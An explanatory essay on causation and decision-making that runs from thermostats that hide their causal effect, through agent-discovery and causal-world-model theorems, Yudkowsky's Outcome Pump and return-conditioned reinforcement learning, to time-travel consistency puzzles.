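In Newcomb's problem, the player's act is strongly correlated with the money in the opaque box but has no effect on it. The opposite happens with a good thermostat, where the heating has a large effect on the room's temperature but is barely correlated with it in the household's records.

Let D be what the weather, open doors and visitors do to the room's temperature, H the contribution of the heating, and T the temperature that results. We can measure each in degrees above or below its usual level, so that all three average zero. Heating warms the room one degree for one degree:

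T = D + H.

The controller sets the heating to cancel the disturbance, apart from a small error E that has nothing to do with D:

H = −D + E.

Putting the second equation into the first gives T = E. The weather term cancels, so the room temperature varies only with the controller's error.

Suppose D has variance 1 and E has variance 0.01, which means that they typically stray by about 1 degree and 0.1 degrees. The variance of H is then 1.01, and its standard deviation is 1.005. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. H contains −D, so its covariance with D is −1. H and T have only E in common, so their covariance is 0.01. Therefore

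corr(H, D) = −1 / (1.005 × 1) = −0.995

corr(H, T) = 0.01 / (1.005 × 0.1) = 0.10

corr(D, T) = 0.

The correlation between heating and temperature weakens as the controller improves. If the error's variance were 0.0001, the correlation would be 0.01. However weak the correlation, turning the heating up by one degree for reasons unconnected with the weather would still make the room one degree warmer.

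### Causes without correlations

Many methods for working out a causal graph from data without experiments assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causal links show up as correlations. More exactly, two variables are uncorrelated (overall, or among cases that agree on some third variable) only if the shape of the graph guarantees it.

The thermostat breaks this assumption. The disturbance affects the temperature directly, by +1, and through the heating, by −1. These effects cancel, although the shape of the graph doesn't require them to. Because disturbance and temperature are uncorrelated overall, a standard discovery method would delete the arrow from disturbance to temperature. Among days with the same heating, however, the two are perfectly correlated. This pattern is the usual sign of two independent causes with a common effect, so the method would draw arrows from both into the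 heating and none out of it, wrongly implying that the heating doesn't affect the temperature.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems exist to produce the exact cancellation that defenders of faithfulness usually say would be an extraordinary coincidence. Engineers design thermostats and cruise controls to cancel disturbances, and body temperature regulation evolved to do the same.

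The equations above do need careful tuning. If the heating cancelled only 90% of the disturbance, the correlation between disturbance and temperature would jump from 0 to 0.71. But Kennaway points out that real controllers don't work by sensing disturbances and calculating a response, since any disturbance they failed to sense would get through unopposed. They sense the variable they control. In his simplest simulation, the output changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the target and the current value:

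rate of change of H = k × (target − T), with T = D + H as before.

He ran this for 1,000 simulated seconds, with a disturbance that varied slowly compared with the controller's response.

| Pair of variables | Correlation in the equations above | Correlation in Kennaway's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and disturbance | −0.995 | −0.999 |
| Heating and temperature | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and temperature | 0 | 0.043 |

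Kennaway estimates that a correlation below about 0.05 in such a run is indistinguishable from zero. The disturbance affects the heating only through the temperature. The disturbance and the heating are almost perfectly correlated with each other, but neither is detectably correlated with the temperature.

This result holds for any value of k. With the target at zero, the temperature is proportional to the heating's rate of change. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because it passes each level about as often on the way down as on the way up. Collecting more data would therefore not produce a correlation between heating and temperature.

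Experiments can reveal the controller, but they need care. If an experimenter puts a lit candle next to the thermostat, the furnace burns less and the rest of the room gets colder, so she may wrongly infer that the furnace detects candles. Forcing the controlled variable to a new value is also awkward, because she either overwhelms the controller and learns little about how it normally works, or just adds another disturbance for it to cancel. Kennaway recommends a test due to William Powers, in which the experimenter disturbs something that should affect the variable and checks whether the variable stays put. If it does, she looks for whatever moved to oppose the disturbance.

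The economist Nick Rowe applies the idea to monetary policy under the name "Milton Friedman's thermostat". As the podcast Macro Musings summarises the analogy, a good thermostat works like a good central bank. If a bank raises interest rates whenever it foresees too much inflation, and judges the amount well, inflation will stay near its target. Interest rates will then move in response to threats to the target but have little correlation with inflation itself, so an economist with only the figures might conclude that interest rates have no effect on inflation.

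Rowe recommends experimenting. In a post quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, he says that a driver who doesn't know which way the steering wheel works should turn it at random in a wide open field. He sees a similar experiment in Sweden, where the central bank raised interest rates because it feared financial instability. Inflation fell, and the bank had to cut rates to below where they had started. This is better evidence than an ordinary rate rise, because the bank wasn't responding to a forecast of inflation. But it is only one episode, and whatever worried the bank may also have affected inflation, in which case the rate rise wouldn't meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

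### Deciding from the records

Suppose a resident takes over the controls. An extra degree of warmth is worth £1 to her, and the fuel for it costs 10p. She has years of records from when the thermostat was in charge. Conditioning on a heating level h gives an expected temperature of

E(T | H = h) = (0.01 / 1.01) × h, or about 0.01 × h,

because days with an extra degree of heating were on average 0.99 degrees colder outside. An intervention gives

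E(T | do(H = h)) = h.

If she follows EDT and conditions on these records, she values an extra degree of heating at 1p − 10p = −9p, so she turns the heating down. If she follows CDT, she values it at £1 − 10p = 90p and turns it up. FDT gives the same result as CDT here, because the weather doesn't depend on her decision procedure.

Nobody defends turning the heating down, so an evidentialist, who is happy to act on the correlation in Newcomb's problem, needs to explain away the correlation here. She replies, as in the case of Cheryl's banana, that a chooser who knows her own reasons has different evidence from someone reading the records. The thermostat's settings were evidence about the weather because the weather determined them, but the settings she chooses need not be such evidence.

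The reply works well in simple cases. If the resident sets the heating by tossing a coin, her setting is independent of the weather, so conditioning on it gives h, as intervening does. If she has looked at the weather and knows that D = d, conditioning gives d + h, and each degree of heating again adds a degree. Even a poor thermometer is enough if the weather influences her choice only through the reading and she knows what the reading is. A follower of EDT can also model this by adding a variable for how the heating was set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) mentions recent philosophical work by Herrmann and colleagues that explores reducing interventions to ordinary probability over a richer set of variables.

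The reply is less secure if she knows only some of her reasons. Suppose she can account for 90% of the variance in the disturbance, but the other 10% comes from a draught that she doesn't consciously notice and that still makes her nudge the dial. After she allows for the part she knows, the remaining variance in her setting is 0.10 from the draught and 0.01 from her own error. Only the error shows up in the temperature, so an extra degree of heating predicts 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09 degrees, of warmth. That warmth is worth 9p, still less than the fuel costs, so she is nearly as badly off as if she knew none of her reasons.

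An evidentialist could say that if a draught causes the resident to pick a setting, she isn't really choosing it. Perhaps so, but then EDT gives good advice only to people whose choices have no hidden causes, and CDT's advice has no such restriction. EDT also has trouble if the resident knows the reading and is certain to follow a fixed rule, because conditioning on any other setting then gives no answer, as with the rusted barometer.

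Designers of learning systems can avoid the problem by building the distinction in. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) derives a rule for an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. The agent learns from its observations by ordinary conditioning but treats its own past acts as interventions, "dropping the evidence they provide", so it never uses its own behaviour as evidence about which environment it is in.

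### Finding an agent by experiment

The thermostat is an optimiser because it makes some temperatures more likely by comparing them with a setting, but it may not be an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at blocking it, but the rock is not an agent by this definition because a wider pipe would not lead to a different rock.

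The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

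To test for agency, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each ordinary one. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and how likely the cheese is to be on each side. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule responds. If she puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse time to learn, the mouse will start going left. It will also go left if she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

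Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the cheese appear wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which mattered only for getting the cheese. If she makes the mouse's choice affect nothing, the mouse stops adapting altogether. The procedure labels a variable as a decision if its rule responds to changes in its consequences, and as a utility if a decision's response to changes in that variable doesn't depend on anything further downstream.

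Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the right picture under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Separate agents must also have separate utilities, so a person and a robot working towards a shared goal are counted as one agent.

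By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone swapped the heater for a cooler, the thermostat would keep following the same rule. In the equations at the start of this section, the temperature would become T = D − H = 2D − E, so the room would vary about twice as much as with no control at all. A thermostat that senses the room's temperature would do worse, since it would run the cooler harder when the room was cold. It can make up for a half-strength heater by running it for longer, but it doesn't need to change its rule to do so. A designer who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy once training has stopped.

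This may seem an odd place to draw the line, and where it falls depends partly on the modeller. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent in a model of the mouse with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them. It also favours a graded measure over a verdict of agent or non-agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes.

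### What a robust agent must have learned

A thermostat that fails when someone changes the heater lacks some causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can't do well across a wide enough range of such changes without causal knowledge. One of its examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

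The theorem is about a single decision made in many versions of an environment. The versions differ by "local interventions", which change a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it, and by mixtures, which apply one of several local interventions at random. If we know an agent's optimal policy for every mixture, in almost all cases we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences its utility.

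The proof looks for the mixtures at which the best act changes. Suppose act A is better than act B by some amount a under one intervention, and B is better than A by an amount b under another. In a mixture that applies the first with probability q, the agent switches acts where

q × a = (1 − q) × b.

If it switches at q = 0.2, a must be four times b. Enough such switching points determine the whole model.

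This rests on several assumptions. The agent is told which change has occurred, and we know its utility function. The variables include all common causes, and at least some changes to the environment alter the best policy. The agent's act doesn't influence the parts of the environment that its utility depends on, which excludes thermostats. "Almost all" also excludes finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the utility but never its average. This exclusion resembles faithfulness, but controllers probably threaten it less, because the agent must also cope with interventions that jam the controller, and these reveal the effects the controller was hiding.

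If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its policies determine an approximate causal model, which may omit some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies. They say the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policy contains the same information as one. The agent needn't consult anything that looks like a causal model.

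This is compatible with Kennaway's view that a controller can work without modelling its environment. A thermostat can deal with any amount of cold weather just by sensing the temperature, as long as heaters still heat. An agent needs the causal model only if it must also handle changes to the heaters and to everything else upstream of its goal. A famous theorem from 1970 was presented as proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and Everitt note that what it proved could be satisfied trivially.

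Later results relax some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that faces many goals in one unchanging environment. They ask it to choose between goals such as "this transition happens at most k times in n attempts" and "it happens more than k times", and infer the transition's probability P from where its choice flips. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the inferred probability is at most

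√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, that is 0.1. An agent that cares only about the next step reveals no predictive model, because it can choose perfectly without one. Coping with new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with changed environments. If two features of the environment change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which influences the other.

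Nayebi weakens the requirement further, from good performance on every goal to good performance on average, and allows for agents that choose at random or see only part of their surroundings. When the agent sees everything, its choices reveal approximately what each act would bring about, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion had it acted differently. In the case of Morgenbesser's coin, an agent may know that a bet on heads wins half the time without knowing whether accepting the bet would have left this toss unchanged. CDT doesn't need that fact, because its scores use only the averages.

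### Influence from the future

Kenton and colleagues note that their definition closely matches one in Scott Garrabrant's essay *Saving Time* (2021). Garrabrant describes agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past. An agent models the consequences of its acts and uses that model to choose among them, so in a sense the consequence causes the act. The mouse's graph similarly has an arrow from the odds on the cheese back to the decision rule, even though the mouse gets the cheese after it chooses.

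The arrow doesn't literally run backwards in time. The odds were in place before the mouse chose, and the mouse had learned them from earlier trials. If someone moves the cheese just after the mouse sets off, the mouse's choice stays the same. Garrabrant proposes that an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, which comes before the actual consequences. He hopes to treat Newcomb's problem similarly, with an abstract model of the player's act coming before the predictor fills the boxes.

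A predictor that scanned the player's brain did have such a model, and the model did cause the money to be there. FDT also needs the model and the act to be similar enough for the player to treat them as one thing, which is less clear. Garrabrant admits that existing causal graphs don't help much. A coarse description of an act is a function of the detailed act, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed act to the coarse description, but he needs it to run the other way.

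Ordinary planning raises no such puzzle, and it requires neither a device that selects histories by how they end nor a physical loop in time. Consider a heating system that uses a weather forecast and comes on at four in the afternoon because frost is forecast for midnight. In the records, afternoon heating goes with cold nights, as if the later cold had caused the earlier heating. But an experimenter who changed only the forecast would change the heating, while one who changed only the weather would not. When the forecast is wrong and the night turns out mild, the heating still comes on at four, and the house gets too hot.

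## The Outcome Pump: selecting a result without choosing the means

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that selects histories by how they end. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified result occurs. If a user points its sensors at a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, they see heads. The pump can't break the laws of physics, but it can change the probabilities of the futures those laws allow.

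Suppose that resets happen one after another, and that each starts a fresh run from the same moment. Let R be the specified result and w a history that ends in R. The first run produces w with probability P(w). With probability 1 − P(R) that run fails, and the next one has the same chance of producing w. Adding up all the runs gives

P(w) × [1 + (1 − P(R)) + (1 − P(R))² + ...] = P(w) / P(R).

This is P(w | R), so the user lives through a history drawn from the ordinary probabilities conditioned on the result. Physicists use the term post-selection for keeping only the runs that produce the result, and some have proposed quantum time loops that work in a similar way. In Yudkowsky's story, the physicists say that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens. This gives the same probabilities without discarding any runs.

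The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. A history's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset. With a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that dispenses money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. A $100 history is ten times as likely as a $10 one not to be reset. But if the machine was originally 1,000 times less likely to pay $100 than $10, it is still 100 times less likely to pay $100.

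### The burning building

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes resets less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

Take the simpler wish for her to be outside. Suppose that, once the user presses Enter, she has a 0.0001 chance of leaving by rescue and a 0.0009 chance of leaving by explosion.

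| What happens | Ordinary probability | Probability after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers carry her out | 0.0001 | 10% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.0009 | 90% |
| She stays inside | 0.999 | 0 |

Selection divides the probabilities of a rescue and an explosion by the same number, 0.001, so an explosion is still nine times as likely as a rescue. The calculation doesn't include the user's strong preference for a rescue, so the most likely route to the result stays the most likely, however bad it is. Rewarding distance makes a rescue even less likely. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to her distance from the centre, and rescuers would take her 20 metres away and an explosion 100 metres, the probability of a rescue falls to about 2%.

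Yudkowsky has suggested measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. In bits, that is

log₂(1 / P(R)) = log₂(1,000), or about 10,

which is about as improbable as ten heads in a row. Asking for her to be outside and alive would take log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. The extra 3.3 bits are what it takes to rule out the explosion.

Forbidding explosions by name is less effective. In the story, the mother then falls from a window and breaks her neck. If such a fall has a probability of 0.0002, it is twice as likely as a rescue. Yudkowsky lists many other things the user cares about, including the mother's health, her state of mind and the family dog, and concludes that a wish is safe only if it contains all of human morality. In a note added in 2024, he says the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values and doesn't claim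 that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them.

The example doesn't quite support so strong a conclusion. With these figures, the short wish "outside and alive" would get her rescued, although perhaps with bad burns. A wish is safe if the likely ways of satisfying it are acceptable, so how much the user has to specify depends on what those ways are.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Histories in which the user presses it are almost certain to be reset, so the pump makes histories in which he doesn't press it more likely, whether because he doesn't want to or because he can't. In the story, a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for the button. The button may still help a good deal. Suppose he would never press it after a rescue, and would fail to press it after an explosion with probability f. An explosion is then the more likely outcome only if 0.0009 × f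 is more than 0.0001, or f is more than 1/9. He should therefore press Enter from a safe distance, where an explosion is less likely to stop him from pressing the button.

### When the pump breaks

A history also survives if the time machine breaks, because a broken machine can't reset anything. Strictly, then, the pump conditions on there being no reset, which isn't quite the same as the wish coming true. Let p be the chance in each run that the wish comes true and q the chance that the machine breaks first. Then

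P(machine broke | no reset) = q / (p + q).

Suppose the machine is very reliable and breaks once in a million runs.

| Chance of the wish coming true in one run | Probability that the user ends up with a broken machine |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

In Yudkowsky's story, a wish that is too unlikely makes the time machine suffer "a spontaneous mechanical failure". If the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down, selecting that outcome takes about 20 bits, so a wish that needs much more than 20 bits will usually end in a breakdown. Making the machine 1,000 times more reliable raises the limit by about 10 bits.

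Sensor errors limit how improbable an outcome the pump can reliably select. If the mother gets out in about one run out of 1,000, but the software mistakes someone in the street for her in one run out of 100, a false match is about ten times as likely as a real exit. The user will then probably find that she is still inside. Selection by survival can mislead observers in a related way, as in one argument about the particle collider.

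### Choosing an act and selecting a history

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimisers into two loose groups. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one, so only the final output matters. A controller, such as the thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. A chess program is a controller that runs a selection process internally, because it considers many moves before making one that it can't take back.

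The pump is a selection process whose options are entire futures. Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others, and the pump does little more than that. It can't steer a run that is going badly, and it doesn't learn from failed runs. To make ten coins all land heads, the pump needs 1,024 runs on average, or 10,240 tosses. Someone who could keep each head and toss only the tails again would need about 20 tosses.

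Demski thinks we can measure fairly objectively how much a selection process has optimised, because its options are laid out and we can compare its output with an option picked at random. For a controller, we have to decide which other paths it might have taken. The pump counts as a selection process if the failed runs really happen. If they never happen, as the story's physicists say, there is only one history, and we can count the pump's ten bits of optimisation only by comparing that history with futures that never occur.

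Selecting a history also differs from choosing an act in what it does with the means. Someone choosing an act A wants to know P(R | A), the probability of success if she does A. The pump produces acts with the probability P(A | R), and by Bayes' rule

P(A | R) = P(R | A) × P(A) / P(R).

The extra factor P(A) is the probability of the act before the pump selects an outcome. Suppose a passer-by at another fire will try the front door with probability 0.9 and the back door with probability 0.1. He would succeed 20% of the time at the front and 80% at the back. CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend the back door. But if a pump selects for a successful rescue, he uses the front door with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%. This doesn't harm the trapped person, because the pump also selects the luck the passer-by needs to succeed. A rescuer without a pump who copied him and used the front door would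 succeed only 20% of the time.

None of the three decision theories describes the pump. They all score acts by how good their results would be, whereas the pump has no list of acts and calculates no scores. EDT looks the most similar because it also uses conditional probabilities, but it conditions on an act to evaluate the results. The pump conditions on a result without specifying which acts lead to it.

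### Should he press Enter?

The user does choose an act, and the theories can advise him, but he has to apply them with care about what the resets can change. Suppose the 0.0009 chance of an explosion is an average over buildings. One building in ten has a leaky gas main and a 0.009 chance of exploding, while the others can't explode. The probability of an explosion, given that the mother gets out, is still 90%.

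But the main was already either leaky or sound when the user pressed Enter, and resetting time to that moment doesn't change it. If the main is leaky, the pump produces an explosion about 99% of the time (0.009/0.0091), and if it is sound, the pump always produces a rescue. A user who doesn't know whether the main is leaky should therefore expect an explosion with a probability of about 10% (0.1 × 0.99) if he presses Enter. The earlier formula is correct only if P stands for chances that are still open at the moment of reset and doesn't include ignorance of facts that are already settled.

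CDT gives the 10% figure because it holds the state of the gas main fixed and calculates what pressing Enter would cause. EDT gives the same figure because it conditions on pressing Enter, which is no evidence of a leak. FDT also gives 10%, unless somebody has filled the gas main according to a prediction of what the user would do. The 90% figure comes from conditioning on the hoped-for result, which no decision theory recommends. The user's choice is therefore an ordinary causal one, although the machine that carries it out works by conditioning.

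If the mother will certainly die unless she gets out, he should use the pump, at least if her survival is all that matters. Even with the original figures, where nothing about the main is settled, the pump raises her chance of survival from 0.0001 to 0.1. If the fire is small and she would survive inside half the time, he should not use it. Either way, he should call the fire brigade first. If the call raises the chance of a rescue from 0.0001 to 0.0081, using the pump then gives a 90% chance of a rescue and a 10% chance of an explosion. The pump multiplies the probabilities of good and bad routes by the same factor, so it is still worth making a good route likelier by ordinary means.

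### Learners that trust their own guesses

Real machine-learning systems can make the same kind of mistake as in the gas main example. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) considered systems that learn to predict an expert's next action and then take the action they predict. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it, so in the training records the opened box always contains the prize.

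Now the model plays with no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it then conditions on this act as if the expert had picked the box, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this false certainty a self-delusion. If the model instead treats the act as an intervention, the probability stays at one half.

A delusion of this sort can survive bad results. In a larger example with five slot machines, the best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. But if the model treats its own play as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they end up twice as high as before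 the play. In one simulated run where machine 1 was the best, a model that updated its odds this way played machine 3 in 19 rounds out of 20 and won five times.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is for the model to treat its own past acts as interventions, the rule from *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. To train a model to do this, they let it act, ask the expert what he would have done at that point, and correct the model towards his answer. The expert must be present and know the hidden facts. They left open how to train the model from recordings alone. Once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording that begins with the model's act may come from a game with the prize in the other box.

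They add that asking such a model to reach a goal also causes a delusion. Choosing a goal is an act, but a model that conditions on reaching the goal treats that choice as evidence about hidden facts. The pump's user would thus come to believe that the gas main was leaking just because he wished his mother out of the building.

Language models also read their own output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained further after the initial text-prediction stage recognise their own output and react to it. A model has to recognise its own words before it can treat them differently from a user's, but it may recognise them and still treat them as evidence.

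### Asking for a high return

Luck after the act is another source of trouble, besides hidden facts. Many systems learn from recorded episodes to predict an act from the current situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. The user then specifies a high return and takes the act the system predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller network trained to do the same thing matched it on most tasks in a standard set, so the method's success seems to come more from conditioning on returns than from the type of network.

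Suppose the records contain two options. A gamble pays 5 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, and a safe option always pays 1. The gamble's mean is

0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.5.

Every record with a return of 5 comes from the gamble, so a system asked for 5 always gambles. It predicts a return of 5 but gets −8.5 on average. More records won't help, because the system has already correctly learned which act precedes a return of 5.

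Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which even a modest request fails. The records contain three acts in equal numbers. One always pays 1, another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the remaining one is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Among episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds used the safe act and one-third used the act that averages −2.5. Imitating them yields

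2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although a return of 1 was available for certain.

They prove that conditioning reaches a goal reliably only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no further information about how the environment responded to the agent's acts. The gamble fails this test because it wins with probability 0.1 overall but with probability 1 among episodes with a return of 5.

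Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into clusters that carry no information about luck. One network assigns the clusters, and a second is trained to predict from them what the environment will do next. The first is trained to make its clusters useless for that prediction but still useful for predicting the agent's acts. The system then conditions on a cluster's average return. In the case of the gamble and the safe option, the gambles would form one cluster with an average of −8.5 and the safe choices another with an average of 1, so a request for the highest available average leads to the safe option.

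In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for conditioning on returns and 70% for a strong method that estimates the value of each act. Conditioning on returns did no better with all 5 million frames than with 5% of the records. In a version of Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, but the paper gives both 0.8 and 0.2 as the best score for conditioning on returns, so the size of the improvement is unclear. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

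Two other papers from 2022 reach similar conclusions. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that conditioning works if the environment is nearly deterministic and the records include enough episodes with the requested return. *Dichotomy of Control*, from Google Research, proposes conditioning only on what the agent controls. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels the recorded episodes to make the Decision Transformer more reliable in games of chance against an opponent.

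### What imitating success achieves

Given these failures, imitating success works surprisingly well. Developers of language models often generate many answers, keep the good ones and train the model on those. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this training never lowers the success rate if success is defined as what the designer cares about and the imitation is exact.

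The passer-by at the two doors has a success rate of 0.26. If he imitates his own successful attempts, he uses the front door 69% of the time and the back door 31%, and his success rate rises to 0.38. Always using the back door would raise it to 0.8. Russo shows that for a single choice like this one, the proportional gain from imitation equals the variance of the acts' success rates divided by the square of their mean, which here is 0.0324/0.0676, or 48%. Imitation therefore achieves almost nothing when the acts' success rates are close. In Russo's example, two acts with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, chosen equally often, go from an average of 0.5 to 0.50005.

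An Outcome Pump would have made every attempt succeed. Russo makes the same distinction. The successful records include lucky responses from the environment, but a policy that imitates the acts in those records "cannot re-create the luck".

The guarantee doesn't cover the gamble, because "a return of 5" is a poor definition of success. Russo's alternative rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and counts each episode as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A loss of 10 becomes 0, the safe 1 becomes 11/15, and a win of 5 becomes 1. The gamble then succeeds 10% of the time and the safe option 73%. A system that began by choosing evenly would pick the safe option 88% of the time after one round and 98% after two.

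This method is cautious, and counting only returns above a threshold as successes can be quicker. In Russo's example, 99 of 100 options have volatile returns averaging 0.5, and one reliably returns about 0.9. A fairly high threshold helps because the reliable option passes it much more often than the others. If the threshold is too high, however, imitating the successes favours the volatile options and the average return falls.

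When a language model writes text, each word it chooses is added to the end, so the result doesn't depend on luck that imitation would fail to reproduce. When the model uses outside tools, the result can depend on such luck. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) trained language-model agents with tools that failed at random. Luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in reward at the start of training and 44% to 53% by step 100.

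*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) measures luck as the value of the situation an act led to, minus the average value of the situations it might have led to. For the gamble, a win is 13.5 points of good luck and a loss is 1.5 points of bad luck, which average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. The paper argues that methods that use hindsight to assign credit still fail to separate luck from skill.

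Another approach compares acts under the same luck. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model to predict what would have happened in a recorded episode if the agent had acted differently and everything random had stayed the same. Morgenbesser's coin concerns the same kind of counterfactual. A winning gamble beats the safe option by 4 and a losing one falls short by 11, and on average the gamble is 9.5 worse. They find this model easier to learn than an ordinary one when the effects of an act are easier to predict than the environment itself.

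*Luck Is Not Skill* tried a simpler version, in which all the attempts being compared faced the same tool failures. Learning improved by 0.037 on average, above the minimum of 0.03 set in advance. But the test also required an improvement in each of the three training runs, and the score fell by 0.002 in one.

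## The time machine: choices in a history that must be consistent

The Outcome Pump discards histories, but its user stays in the present. In most time-travel stories, someone travels to the past with plans of her own. If there is only one history, it already contains her arrival and everything she does afterwards, so her choices must be consistent with a past she may know a lot about.

The grandfather paradox is the usual reason for thinking time travel impossible. Tim travels back to a time before his father's birth and sets out to shoot his grandfather. If he succeeds, he will never be born and can't have made the trip. In *Time Travel, Coincidences and Counterfactuals*, Sider (2002) gives a version in which a traveller tries to kill his infant self, and notes that some people conclude from the contradiction that time travel is impossible.

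The paradox can arise without people or free will. The philosopher John Earman described a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on only if a sensor detects the returning probe. The rocket therefore seems to fire the probe if and only if it doesn't.

### What Tim can do

David Lewis gave the best-known answer in 1976. *Time Travel* (Richmond, 2022) explains that, on Lewis's account, Tim can kill his grandfather relative to the facts that he has a good aim and a steady hand, but not relative to the fact that his target will grow up to be his grandfather. Both claims are true, and neither implies that he does it. Tim will fail for some ordinary reason, such as a jammed gun or a change of heart, and no contradiction arises.

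The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin disagrees. She argues that Tim can't kill his grandfather in any ordinary sense of "can", because no world like ours contains his success. Richard Hanley replies with cases in which the victim dies and a suitable replacement takes over his role in history. (A traveller might also fake the death, a kind of trick that matters again for the oracle.)

The physicist Igor Novikov proposed the self-consistency principle, that events on a time loop never contradict one another. Under a companion principle, "no new physics", a loop somewhere in the universe doesn't change what can happen in any small region, so a traveller's gun should work like any other gun. Novikov's principle guarantees that Tim fails, but it doesn't specify how he fails or how often people like Tim will turn up.

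### A grid with a loop in it

Yudkowsky's essay *Causal Universes* (2012) illustrates self-consistency with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every tick, a cell with two live neighbours keeps its state, a cell with three becomes or stays alive, and any other cell becomes or stays dead. Yudkowsky runs a 4-by-4 grid for three ticks, but changes the rules so that on tick 2 a particular cell takes the state it will have on tick 3.

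The number of live neighbours on tick 2 decides how many histories obey the rules.

| Live neighbours on tick 2 | If the cell is dead on tick 2, then on tick 3 it is | If it is alive on tick 2, then on tick 3 it is | Consistent histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | dead | alive | two |
| Three | alive | alive | one (alive) |
| Any other number | dead | dead | one (dead) |

If the cell has two live neighbours, it may be alive throughout or dead throughout. Although every rule is deterministic, the starting position doesn't determine which of the two histories happens. Nothing earlier explains the cell's state.

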